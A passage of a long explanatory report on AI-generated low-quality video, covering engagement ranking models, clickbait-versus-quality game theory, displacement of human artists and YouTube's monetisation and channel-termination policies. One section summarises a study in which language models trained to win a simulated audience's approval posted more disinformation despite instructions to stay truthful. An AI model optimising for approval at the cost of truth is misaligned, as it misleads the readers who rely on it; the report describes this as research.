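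Even so, searching doesn't always hurt viewers. If all 100 human producers in the first example tested ten versions each, the top score would rise to about 4.5 and the winner's value to about 2.1. X would differ less between videos, so V would affect the ranking more. The gap would still widen, to about 2.4. Viewers are more likely to lose out if the producers who test most make the least valuable videos.

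The brute-force comparison mentioned earlier comes from 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, which cites a clip with 362 million views of a creature turning into a spider and then a giraffe in a shopping centre. The comparison fits posting at random better than it fits searching, because a video maker can see which version came closest, while someone guessing a PIN learns only that a guess was wrong.

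The makers in the Chinese fieldwork that the ADM+S Centre summarised learned in this way, treating cheap videos as "disposable experiments". Tang and Wikström, two of the researchers, report that after a success on TikTok, a search for "pet dance motorcycle" returned hundreds of videos that used the same AI template, and some accounts posted dozens a day. Instead of testing their own videos, other makers took ones that had already gone viral on Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, added AI translation and posted them abroad, often through dozens of accounts aimed at different countries.

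Posting many videos doesn't prove that a producer is testing different versions. Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts specialising in automated AI production had posted over 80% of the AI content in TikTok's search results. Any of these accounts might compare versions carefully or never look at its results. For AI-made children's channels on YouTube, no study has counted how many versions producers try or examined how they choose among them.

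*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write ads by rewarding it for text that had earned clicks. In a large randomised test, people clicked more often on ads from advertisers who had this model than on ads from those who had an older one. Advertisers with the new model also used about three more text variations each, but they didn't create noticeably more ads.

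More clicks could still mean that people found the ads more useful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what else changes when a model learns from an audience. They had two small language models write pairs of social media posts about news articles. Twenty readers simulated by another model chose the post they preferred in each pair, and the researchers trained the writing models on the winners. In one version, the writing models also learned to predict the readers' reasons.

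After that version of the training, which optimised for an audience, the writer based on Alibaba's Qwen beat the untrained version in about 57.5% of contests. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, despite instructions to stay truthful. The writer based on Meta's Llama also became more popular, winning about 52.4% of contests, but the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

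The experiment used simulated readers and text posts, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for video. People took part only in a separate test with product descriptions, where they preferred the trained model's text in 56.2% of comparisons.

A higher score can come from serving viewers better. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) reports a field experiment in which a video platform gave some producers AI-written titles. People watched more of those producers' videos, which the paper attributes to more accurate recommendations. Producers with and without the titles made about 5.2 videos each, so greater output doesn't explain the result. If a clearer title helps a video reach people who want it, V rises along with M.

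### What researchers would have to measure

To find out which of these cases describes a real feed, researchers would first need a measure of V that doesn't depend on engagement. For children's videos, they could ask parents to watch whole videos and rate them.

They could then compare AI and human videos that hold children's attention equally well. In the earlier example, AI videos were worth one point less than human videos with the same score. If real parents rated such pairs about equally, adding AI videos would not lower value in the way the table shows. Much lower ratings for the AI videos would mean that the ranking system was overrating them.

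Measuring the tails would take a different sample. If one video in 10,000 has an extreme X, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one. Researchers would have to rate many of the highest-scoring videos, and do so again as the pool grew, to see whether those videos were getting better or worse. They would also need each producer's records of how many versions it tested.

Public view counts can't replace this work. A few AI videos have millions of views while most have hundreds, but part of that gap arises because YouTube's ranking system keeps showing some videos, so it doesn't establish that X is heavy-tailed. Watch time per showing would be a better measure. A 30-second Short can hold a child for only 30 seconds unless it repeats, which limits this measure for Shorts but not for a long autoplay session.

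Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can tell in advance which case applies. Nobody can calculate how far a proxy departs from the true goal, because nobody can write that goal as a formula. They therefore treat the strong form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. The objection has less force for a children's feed, because a parent can judge a video without a formula. But ratings of today's videos wouldn't show which videos would rank highest in a pool ten times larger.

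### Ranking on more than engagement

The most important objection to the model is that a real ranking system doesn't have to rank by M alone. Personalised ranking, for example, gives each viewer a different top video. A song about one child's favourite digger may have a high V for that child and a V near zero for anyone else, and a larger pool is more likely to contain it. But personalisation can also select whatever captures a particular child's attention, so it may increase X as well as V.

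A platform could also consider a video's source. In the earlier example, AI videos are worth one point less than other videos with the same score. If the ranking system corrected for this difference, the 10,000 AI videos would hardly ever win, and the winner's value would stay at about 1.77. Because many AI videos carry no label, the same correction could be based on a channel's record instead.

Platforms can also ask viewers directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video recommender that learns from answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Its designers argue that viewers' behaviour alone is a poor measure of satisfaction.

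The model shows roughly how much such answers could help. Suppose the platform also has a satisfaction score for every video that measures V with an independent error as large as X, and ranks videos by the sum of the two scores. With 100 human videos, the winner's value is 2.05 instead of 1.77. Adding the 10,000 worse AI videos lowers it to 1.93, which is still higher than the 1.77 from ranking by engagement alone with no AI videos.

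That calculation is optimistic, because most new videos would have no answers. A platform would have to predict satisfaction from other data, and producers could learn to make videos that score well on the prediction.

A platform may also have little reason to include satisfaction in its ranking. In the same example with 100 human videos, doing so lowers the winner's engagement score from 3.55 to 3.07, and engagement brings in advertising money. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, found that ranking by what people say they want was a promising addition to ranking by engagement. Its participants thought platforms still rely on engagement because of the companies' incentives, not because of what users value.

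## When cheaper production raises or lowers quality

The calculations so far show which video a ranking system would pick if each video's value is fixed. But producers choose how good to make a video, and their choice takes into account the ranking and their rivals. When tricks get cheaper, a producer may use more of them or spend the savings on a better song. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can show which happens under a given set of assumptions.

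### Two kinds of effort

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, divide a producer's effort into quality and gaming. Quality raises engagement and benefits the viewer. Gaming also raises engagement, but it makes the video worse for the viewer. In the simplest version of their model:

- engagement = quality + gaming
- cost to the producer = quality + γ × gaming
- value to the viewer = quality − gaming ÷ t + baseline

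A unit of gaming costs γ (gamma), which is below 1, so gaming is the cheaper way to earn engagement. The viewer's tolerance for gaming is t. The baseline is what a video made with no effort is worth to the viewer, compared with doing something else.

Each producer makes one video without knowing what the others will make. The platform rules out any video whose value to the viewer is below zero, because the viewer would leave rather than watch it, and shows the one with the highest engagement among the rest. The producer of the chosen video earns 1 and the others earn nothing. Immorlica and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no producer could do better by changing only their own plan.

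### Why quality can fall when gaming gets more expensive

Their Theorem 4 proves that when all viewers have the same tolerance, the average quality they consume falls as gaming becomes more expensive (as γ rises), even though one might expect the expense to push producers towards quality.

Suppose that tolerance is 1, so one unit of gaming cancels one unit of quality, and that the baseline is 0. A producer who adds gaming must then add an equal amount of quality to keep the viewer. The prize is 1, so no producer puts in more than 1 unit of effort. A producer who puts in the full unit can reach a quality of 1/(1 + γ). That is 1 when gaming takes no effort and 0.67 when γ is 0.5, because a third of the effort then goes into gaming.

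A rival could narrowly outdo a predictable video, so in equilibrium producers randomly vary how much of their budget they spend. With two producers, quality is spread evenly between zero and the maximum. The video the platform shows averages two-thirds of the maximum, which is 0.67 when gaming is free and 0.44 when γ is 0.5.

Higher quality doesn't necessarily mean more value to the viewer. In this example, gaming cancels all the quality, so the viewer gains nothing whether the cost of gaming, γ, is 0.5 or zero. Lowering γ from 0.5 to zero raises quality, but it also widens the proxy–goal gap from 0.89 to 1.33, matching the rise in the average engagement of the video shown.

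If the platform could rank by quality alone, producers would have no reason to game the ranking. The average quality of the video shown would be 0.67 regardless of the cost of gaming, and the viewer would get the full benefit of that quality. Immorlica and colleagues call this an idealised comparison, because a platform often can't observe quality directly.

Viewers can even be worse off under engagement ranking than if the platform chose videos at random. Theorem 9 proves this for viewers with the same tolerance whenever the baseline is above zero. With a baseline of 0.5 and free gaming, producers ranked by engagement add gaming until the viewer is about to leave, so the video is worth nothing to the viewer. Under random choice, effort doesn't improve a producer's chances of being chosen, so producers make none and the viewer gets the baseline of 0.5. If the cost of gaming, γ, rises to 0.5,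 the viewer still gets only about 0.01 under engagement ranking.

The result depends on effortless videos being better than nothing. In the earlier example, where the baseline is 0, engagement ranking and random choice both leave the viewer with zero. The result can also reverse when viewers differ in tolerance. Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases with two kinds of viewer, and engagement ranking beats random choice in some and loses in others.

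The case for cheap gaming is also weaker when viewers differ in how much gaming they tolerate. If their tolerances are far enough apart, a producer has to aim at one group and can win only that group's views, so it has little reason to invest much in quality. In one constructed example with ten groups and gaming that costs nothing, the average quality consumed is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. With enough groups, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking.

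### A weak test on Twitter

The model also predicts that content with more gaming tends to be higher quality, because producers need quality to stop viewers from leaving over the gaming. Immorlica and colleagues tested this using a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. The researchers measured gaming by how angry each tweet's author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the tweet's number of favourites (likes).

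The rank correlation between a tweet's anger and its favourites was 0.131 in the personalised feeds and 0.086 in the chronological ones. For political tweets, it was 0.092 in the personalised feeds and 0.138 in the chronological ones. For other tweets, it was 0.048 and 0.004 respectively, and the 0.004 could easily be chance. Even at the highest of these correlations, anger accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how tweets rank by favourites. The researchers suggest that participants may have used the anger scale differently from one another, which would weaken the correlation.

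A bigger problem is that favourites are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites directly, the correlation would be positive even if angry tweets were no better than others. The data are compatible with the model but give little reason to prefer it to a simpler explanation.

### When AI makes quality and entry cheaper too

Theorem 4 applies only to changes in the cost of gaming. Generative AI also makes it cheaper to produce a well-drawn character or a clear voice, and it lets people who could not have made a video before enter the market. The calculations below extend the model to these cases, which Immorlica and colleagues don't cover.

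In the first case, AI halves the cost of both kinds of effort and γ starts at 0.5. Producers can afford twice as much of each, so the average quality of the video shown doubles from 0.44 to 0.89. Gaming also doubles, the viewer still gains nothing, and the gap doubles to 1.78.

If AI instead makes quality the cheaper way to earn engagement, producers have no reason to game. When a unit of quality costs 0.4 and a unit of gaming still costs 0.5, the video shown has an average quality of 1.67, all of which reaches the viewer, and the gap disappears. Whether AI helps viewers in this model therefore depends on whether quality or gaming becomes cheaper per unit of engagement, which a general fall in costs doesn't determine.

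Economic models make different assumptions about the quality of AI work. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), AI can cut a creator's costs, and the result can be better or worse than human work, depending on the tool and the task. The model also assumes that higher quality brings more engagement, and it doesn't include gaming as a separate choice.

For children's videos, the cost figures given earlier suggest that AI has lowered the cost of some parts of quality more than others. Pictures and sound have become very cheap, but a person still has to check that the letters in an alphabet song are right. In the example of the 30-second short, an hour of labour cost nearly three times as much as the clips. A producer can skip that hour without losing a toddler's attention, and bright colours and quick cuts cost almost nothing to generate. This suggests that gaming the recommendation algorithm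 remains the cheaper route, but nobody has measured how much engagement each kind of effort produces.

Cheaper entry can also lower each producer's effort by attracting more producers. In the original example with free gaming, their combined spending on the chance of winning averages 1 however many compete, so each spends less on average as their number grows.

| Producers | Average quality of all videos | Average quality of the video shown |
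|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With 100 producers, the typical video involves almost no effort, yet the winning video's quality has fallen by only a quarter. A market can fill up with nearly worthless videos without a comparable fall in the quality of what people watch. In the previous section's model, a larger pool of equally good videos raised the winner's value, but producers in that model didn't cut their effort as competition grew.

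The table assumes that all producers follow the same strategy, but other outcomes are possible. With three producers, for instance, one may make no effort while the other two compete as if they were the only two.

### When viewers don't leave

Producers in the model put effort into quality only because viewers would otherwise leave. If viewers never left, all effort would go to gaming. Immorlica and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from their assumptions, because a unit of effort adds one unit of engagement when it goes to quality and 1/γ units, which is more than one, when it goes to gaming.

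This table compares the two cases for two producers, with tolerance 1 and a baseline of 0. The figures are averages for the video the platform shows.

| Viewers | γ | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Value to the viewer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can leave | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Can leave | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Always stay | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 2.67 |
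| Always stay | 0.25 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | −2.67 | 5.33 |

Halving the cost of gaming the recommendation algorithm raises quality a little when viewers can leave. When they stay, the same change makes them twice as badly off, and quality is zero whenever the cost of gaming is below 1.

Small children watching with autoplay on may be closer to the second case, because they rarely choose what plays next. The model's viewers roughly weigh a video against other ways to spend their time, and a toddler can't compare a video with an afternoon at the playground. One version of the model includes "moreish" videos, which keep people watching after they have stopped benefiting, but even in that version viewers avoid anything that would leave them worse off overall.

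The quality producers supply depends on how bad a video has to be before children get bored or parents take the tablet away. Suppose a parent steps in only when the value falls below −1, and γ is 0.5. The highest quality a producer can afford while matching the most gaming the parent will tolerate is then 0.33, half of what it was when viewers left at zero. If the parent waits until the value falls below −2, producers supply no quality at all. Between those extremes, Theorem 4 still holds in a weaker form because cheaper gaming frees up some money for quality, but the child is worse off than if the video had never played.

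The leaving condition looks more realistic for adults on Facebook, who can scroll past a picture in a second. But it still assumes that people can judge what they are looking at, and someone taken in by a fake historical photograph has no reason to leave.

### When free AI content supplies the wrong things

The discussion so far has assumed that all viewers agree on what quality is. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) looks at variety instead. All the pictures in its model are equally good, but people prefer different ones. For instance, among people who want a picture of a dog with a tennis ball, some want a particular breed or setting.

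Each creator can make one picture by hand, which costs money and matches the creator's taste, or generate one for free without controlling which kind of picture comes out. People like pictures close to their taste, and a creator earns more where demand is high relative to supply. Engagement, and with it the platform's revenue, is highest when the mix of pictures matches the mix of tastes.

A free generator always stops the mix of pictures creators make from matching people's tastes, unless its own output matches those tastes exactly. If the mix did match, creators would earn the same from any kind of picture, and those working by hand would save money by switching to AI. As they switch, the kinds of picture the generator tends to make become too common. If the generator's mix is close enough to people's tastes, every creator switches and the platform ends up with only AI content.

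In one of Chaimanowong's examples, tastes fall into two equal halves and the generator produces too little for one of them. Working by hand costs as much as a creator would earn if supply matched demand. Some people keep working by hand until about 14% of the generator's output serves the underserved half, because scarcity there makes it pay, but nobody does above that level. If the share is 15%, the platform gets about 7% less engagement than it would if supply matched demand perfectly.

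The losses were larger in a simulation with a poorly trained generator and two clusters of taste. The platform's revenue was 0.781 out of a possible 0.9. In a longer simulation, each new generator was trained on the platform's content from the previous round. By the tenth round, most of the content lay midway between the two clusters, where few people's tastes were, and revenue had fallen to 0.705.

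The platform could recover some of the loss by paying a bonus for every item that earned more than a set amount. The bonus applied whether or not AI had made the item, so the platform didn't need an AI detector. In the single-round simulation, this raised revenue to 0.862, or 0.806 after bonuses. The bonuses gave creators a reason to work by hand again where supply was short.

Other models give less support for paying creators. Chaimanowong cites one by Luo, Manzoor and Yang in which compensation makes creators better off, but the platform earns most without it. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), the platform earns less from creators' work than from AI content, so it sells as much AI content as it can without losing the creators it needs. Paying for training data is also a different policy from rewarding items that people like.

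Chaimanowong's model fits mass production imperfectly, because each creator makes only one item, so nobody floods the platform, and AI users can't target neglected tastes. The makers in the Chinese fieldwork did target tastes, by copying what had worked. Copying would fill profitable gaps faster than random output does, though it might also crowd the most popular themes. The model is most useful for showing that a platform can lose engagement, its own measure of success, even when no item is bad and nobody manipulates the ranking.

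### Which human producers stay

In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when human producers can survive competition with AI. They model the competition as a Tullock contest, in which each competitor's share of the prize, here attention, equals their share of the total effort. A producer who makes a tenth of all human content gets a tenth of the attention when there is no AI content, and a twentieth if AI adds as much content as all the humans combined.

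In this model, AI learns from human work, so its output depends on human output. Yao and colleagues first treat AI as one outside competitor and prove that, under mild conditions, the competition has a single stable outcome. In a large market, AI can reduce total human output by at most a factor that depends on how efficiently it uses human material. Individual producers can still lose heavily, and in simulations both the output and the earnings of human producers fell as AI improved.

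The model then allows any producer to switch to AI at no cost. When producers compete over a single topic, there is a stable outcome in which those with the highest costs switch and the most efficient continue without AI. If the number of producers grows much faster than the audience, nearly everyone switches. In the simulations, as AI approached its full ability, the average output and earnings of the few who continued without it rose, sometimes above those of AI users, because so many human competitors had gone.

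With several topics, the competition may never settle. In one example with two creators, the first switches to AI, and the second responds to the tougher competition by making less. The AI then has less work to train on and gets worse, so the first creator goes back to working by hand. That gives the second a reason to switch, and the cycle starts again.

In this model, human creators and AI coexist partly because AI gets worse when people make less. Existing generators keep what they have already learned, which weakens this protection for human creators. Yao and colleagues also combine quality and quantity into one number, so a thousand careless videos can count for as much as a few good ones. The model can indicate who might stop working by hand, but not whether viewers will be better off.

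Human creators may be most easily displaced by AI on material that doesn't date. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) models a repeated contest between one human, who represents all human creators, and one AI that improves as the human produces more. Old news loses its value to the AI, so it needs a steady supply of new human work. On topics such as historical facts, the AI keeps everything it has learned, and making more eventually stops being worthwhile for the human. Nursery rhymes and alphabet songs, which are common among AI-made children's videos, resemble historical facts in this respect.

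### What happened to human artists

The best field evidence on displacement comes from illustration. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a large Japanese site for art in the style of anime and manga. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that could imitate this style. By November about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. The share was lower for comics because the generator struggled to keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next.

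Kim and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect, comparing the change in uploads by illustrators who didn't use AI with the change in uploads by comic artists. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole site. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists' uploads. The fall was 14.3% among illustrators who linked to a site where they sold their work.

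Two findings suggest that competition for attention caused at least some of the decline. Illustrations got fewer bookmarks per post after the launch, and uploads fell more among artists whose main subject, such as *Pokémon*, had attracted more AI images. The most exposed 15% of illustrators also changed what they drew, avoiding descriptive tags common on AI images and covering more subjects. This is roughly what Chaimanowong's model would predict for people looking for gaps that AI has left.

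Other results on Pixiv fit the models less well. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists adopted AI, whereas Chaimanowong expects many human creators to switch, as do Yao and colleagues. Newcomers probably posted most of the AI images. The decline was also disproportionately large among the most prolific 1% of artists, whereas the contest model predicts that the most efficient producers stay. Prolific artists may not be the most efficient in the model's sense, but the result gives reason to doubt that AI removes only weak competitors.

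Kim and colleagues add that earlier studies of popular artists may overstate the average loss for the same reason. Their own estimate could be too low, because AI images also reached comics, though on a smaller scale. Newer tools are better at keeping characters consistent, so comic artists may now be less protected.

Artists may also react to how much a platform seems to value their work. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. The study attributes both changes to the attitude towards human work that each policy signalled. If that is right, some artists leave before AI content has taken any of their audience, because they expect the platform to stop valuing their work. This can't explain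 why losses on Pixiv varied with the number of AI images in an artist's subject.

In a market for stock images, human artists left while buyers apparently got better pictures. Goldberg and Lam (*Generative AI in Equilibrium*, 2025) studied a large platform that began allowing AI images in December 2022 but, for legal reasons, kept them out of some categories, such as images containing brand names. They used those categories as a comparison group.

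Where the platform allowed AI images, the number of artists working without AI fell by about 23%, but so many AI users joined that the total number of active artists rose by 88%. New images rose by about 78% and total sales by 39%, although sales of images made without AI fell substantially. Variety increased by 28% to 35%, depending on how Goldberg and Lam measured it.

The average quality of new images rose by about 2%. Images by the remaining human artists improved too, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that weaker artists were leaving, as Yao and colleagues would predict. However, Goldberg and Lam measure quality by predicted sales, which reflect what buyers choose but don't separately measure how satisfied they are afterwards.

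Production in some niches there shifted almost entirely to AI, and sales grew proportionally more in small markets than in large ones. This is evidence against the idea that specialised work will always be safe for humans, and it supports Kommers and colleagues' argument that cheap generation fills a shortage.

The stock-image market has safeguards that a children's feed mostly lacks. Staff check every submission for technical quality and originality. Buyers search for what they need, compare several images and pick one they are willing to publish, so an eye-catching but useless picture earns little. In the clickbait model's terms, these buyers leave easily, as e-book buyers do. None of these studies covers a feed that plays the next video automatically, or follows the people who make children's songs by hand. The field evidence therefore comes mainly from settings where the theory predicts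 the least harm to quality.

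## What platforms remove, label and stop paying for

The stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied checks every picture before publishing it. YouTube receives more than 20 million uploads a day and mostly acts after publication, by deleting channels, labelling videos or ending payments. Whether these measures discourage mass production depends on how much they reduce an operator's expected income.

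### When losing a channel deters an operator

An operator who is considering a new channel can estimate its profit like this:

expected profit = daily revenue × expected channel life − set-up cost

Daily revenue is what remains after paying for the clips, and channel life counts only the days on which the channel earns money.

As an invented example, suppose it takes 120 hours to get a channel into the Partner Program. At $5 an hour, as in the earlier examples, set-up costs $600. If the channel then earns $10 a day after expenses, it has to last 60 days to break even. An operator whose channels last 30 days on average loses $300 on each and has no reason to open another. If they last 180 days, each makes a $1,200 profit, and the operator will replace every channel that YouTube terminates.

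A replacement channel may cost much less than the first, because the operator still has the prompts and characters and knows what draws views. The last column of the table assumes this cuts the set-up cost to $100. The second column assumes a channel runs the same risk of termination every day.

| Average channel life | Share YouTube terminates each month | Profit with $600 set-up | Profit with $100 set-up |
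|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 64% | −$300 | $200 |
| 60 days | 40% | $0 | $500 |
| 180 days | 15% | $1,200 | $1,700 |

In this example, YouTube would have to terminate more than 40% of such channels every month to deter newcomers, and about 96% to deter operators who can start again for $100.

YouTube's rules make it harder to start again after a penalty. YouTube says people who have lost a channel or its payments may not use other channels to get around the penalty, and that it can withhold earnings connected with a violation. If it withheld the last 60 days' earnings, a channel that cost $600 to set up would have to last 120 days to break even instead of 60.

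Operators can also buy an established channel. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that changed identity, examined channels advertised on the marketplace Fameswap and a random sample from Social Blade. In the random sample, an estimated 0.25% of channels changed identity completely between January and March 2025, and channels that used AI were more likely to do so. Many of the accounts studied also had sources of income outside YouTube, which they would keep if they lost advertising revenue.

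### The July 2025 pay rule and the first removals

On 15 July 2025 YouTube renamed its Partner Program rule on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content". It called the update minor and said mass-produced videos had never qualified for payment. The rule excludes channels whose videos appear to follow a template with little variation or would be easy to reproduce at scale. If some of a channel's videos break the rule, the whole channel can lose payments. Reviewers can't watch every video, so they may focus on a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and those that account for most of its watch time.

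YouTube also has separate quality standards for channels made for children, and it can suspend a channel from the Partner Program for focusing heavily on low-quality material. Under the standards, low-quality videos include those that only pretend to teach something, have titles stuffed with popular keywords, put well-known characters in inappropriate situations, or are hard to follow, a flaw YouTube links to mass production. Many Elsagate videos would have failed several of these standards. But the written standards don't show how often reviewers apply them.

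Stanusch and colleagues doubted that the July rule would do much about AI slop while platforms kept adding AI tools for creators and advertisers.

Several later removals came after outsiders drew attention to particular channels. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) reports that YouTube suspended most of the channels during the investigation, by which time their videos had more than five million views. In December YouTube terminated two channels that published AI-made trailers for nonexistent films. They had over two million subscribers and a billion views, according to the OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025).

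### How many of Kapwing's channels YouTube removed

In January 2026 Kapwing checked its list of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels and found that 16 had disappeared or had no videos left. Those 16 had a total of 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to Net Influencer. The most popular was Cuentos Facinantes, a Spanish-language channel that posted videos based on the *Dragon Ball* cartoons.

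YouTube terminated 11 of the missing channels, a spokesperson confirmed to The Verge (Roth, 2026, *YouTube's top AI slop channels are disappearing*). It had suspended another from the Partner Program, and the owners of the rest had renamed them, made them private or deleted them. The terminations were for spam, deception or scams, so they aren't evidence that the July pay rule was working. Tubefilter (2026), which counted 18 or more missing channels, found that AI slop was still prevalent on YouTube.

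YouTube reports 200 billion Shorts views a day, so the channels' lifetime views equal about 34 minutes of Shorts viewing. Removing them could still have deterred other operators if it made the business look too risky. But a successful channel can earn a lot before YouTube acts. The oldest video Kapwing found on Cuentos Facinantes dated from 8 January 2025, so the channel may have had a year to earn money from its AI videos.

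Kapwing put the 16 channels' combined earnings at $9.8 million a year, or about $1,680 a day each, again using Social Blade's estimates. If one new channel in 100 earned this much and the other 99 earned nothing, the average would be $16.80 a day per channel, enough to recover a $600 set-up cost in 36 days. At three cents per thousand views, the lower rate used earlier, the average would be about 24 cents a day, and recovering the set-up cost would take nearly seven years. In this example, the rate of pay matters far more than any plausible change in how quickly YouTube terminates channels.

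### What YouTube announced in 2026

A few weeks before Kapwing's update, Neal Mohan promised in YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026) to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on the systems YouTube already used against spam and clickbait. But he also argued that YouTube shouldn't impose its own ideas of what is worth watching, because some genres that once seemed odd, such as videos of people playing video games, are now mainstream.

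On 17 March YouTube began asking some viewers how much a video felt like AI slop, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop*. The survey captures something watch time can't, but it doesn't measure whether the video was worth watching. A viewer could enjoy a clip and call it slop because it looks AI-generated, or dislike a human-made video that doesn't seem like slop. The survey would include toddlers' views only if an adult answered for them.

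YouTube tightened its advertising rules in the same month. It says videos that combine shocking or disgusting content, such as gore, with young-looking people or animals in distress can no longer earn advertising revenue.

YouTube renamed its pay rule again in July, to "generic or repetitive content". Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) lists three kinds of material that can't earn money.

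- **Generic or repetitive content.** One of YouTube's examples is videos that put characters in the same situation again and again, with the same outcome.
- **Unsatisfying or off-putting content.** This includes series about animals in exaggerated distress, unrelated AI clips joined together to shock people, and realistic fakes of disasters or celebrity deaths.
- **AI personas on sensitive topics.** An AI-generated "doctor" who recommends remedies would fall into this group.

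YouTube said this was not a new policy. Matt Halprin, its vice president of trust and safety, said in a company video that a channel can lose its place in the Partner Program for off-putting content, whether or not it uses AI. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* says the rules apply only to payment, and the videos can stay online if they follow YouTube's general guidelines. Engadget's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, from August, says YouTube will remove such videos, but also says the changes affect only people who want to earn money from them. It quotes Halprin calling YouTube "agnostic" about which tools creators use.

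YouTube adopted a different kind of pay rule for music in December. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, reports that the company is ending payments for AI-generated music because it wants to connect fans with high-quality music made by humans. A day earlier, Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, had described this as a plan, a week after the streaming service Tidal took a strict position against AI music. YouTube's earlier pay rules penalised low effort or deception, whereas this one depends on how the music was made. It could reduce the income of channels that publish AI-generated nursery rhymes, if YouTube counts those as music.

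### Terminating linked channels together

AI-generated videos are hard to catch with software that searches for copies, because each one differs slightly from the rest. But the accounts that post them may share equipment, scripts and habits, so Google researchers have designed a system that looks for groups of related channels and terminates each group together.

Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe a detection system in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. It uses technical signals and the timing of activity to group accounts that probably belong to the same person or automated script, and it checks whether the channels' videos look synthetic and resemble one another. A language model then uses a summary of each channel's pictures, sound, titles and upload pace to estimate how likely the channel is to break the rules. The system acts automatically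 on very high scores and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. Engineers can quickly adapt the language model to a new video generator by retraining a small add-on.

Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report in one published abstract of the paper that the system terminated 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels on "a major" video platform in six months. The full text omits these totals but adds that under 1% of decisions were overturned. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), another abstract, doesn't mention terminations and describes a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week. None of the three versions names YouTube. Despite its headline, Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* warns readers not to treat the paper as confirmation of what YouTube uses.

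Even if all the figures describe YouTube, they don't include the channels' views, how many channels were aimed at children or how many operators came back. One channel with a large audience, such as Cuentos Facinantes, would matter more to viewers than a hundred thousand channels without an audience.

The overturn rate is also a poor measure of wrongful terminations, because it leaves out people who never appealed and people who appealed and lost, as Fstoppers notes. In tests, the part of the system that assesses content was right 95% of the time when it recommended action against stories read by synthetic voices. If terminations were equally accurate, about 6,500 of the 130,000 would be mistakes. If the overturn rate is below 1% of all terminations, the platform reversed fewer than 1,300. The number of mistakes could be well below 6,500, since the system also requires evidence that the channels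 are linked.

In the tests, the system caught 83% of the offending stories and 68% of the offending sexual material. For shock and gore that endangers children, Mathur and colleagues give results only for automatic approvals, 28% of which were wrong.

Terminating whole groups of channels can still turn an operator's profit into a loss. Suppose someone runs ten of the $10-a-day channels from the earlier example, each of which would last 180 days if YouTube found it separately. If finding any one of them exposes all ten, their expected life falls to about 18 days, and the operator loses roughly $415 on each. But the groups in the abstract averaged only 2.6 channels. At that size, expected life would be about 69 days, and each channel would still make a profit of about $95. Operators therefore have a reason to keep their channels in small, separate groups.

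*The Synthetic Gap*, a companion paper by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, acknowledges that signals of coordination often miss cases. Someone who publishes thousands of videos on a single channel may not belong to any group. The paper also describes a delay between a new technique and a defence against it, during which channels can keep earning.

### Labels and the exemption for cartoons

YouTube labels videos made with its own AI tools and requires creators to disclose altered or synthetic content if it looks realistic. Lajka reported in The New York Times that the disclosure rule doesn't cover cartoons. That probably exempts many of the AI-generated nursery rhymes and lullabies that Mintz and Bozzi found.

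The exemption makes sense if labels exist to stop people from mistaking fake events for real ones, since a cartoon bear doesn't mislead anyone in that way. But a parent may want to know that software wrote an alphabet song, even if the pictures don't look real, because nobody may have checked the letters.

Labels would do more for two-year-olds, who can't read them, if parents could use the labels to block AI-generated videos in advance. Pinterest has introduced filters for AI-generated content, according to Li and Banks, while TikTok is extending its automatic labels with help from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that sets standards for recording where a file came from. But Mathur and colleagues point out that abusers often delete such records or use open-source generators that never add them.

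### Fairplay's demands and YouTube's reply

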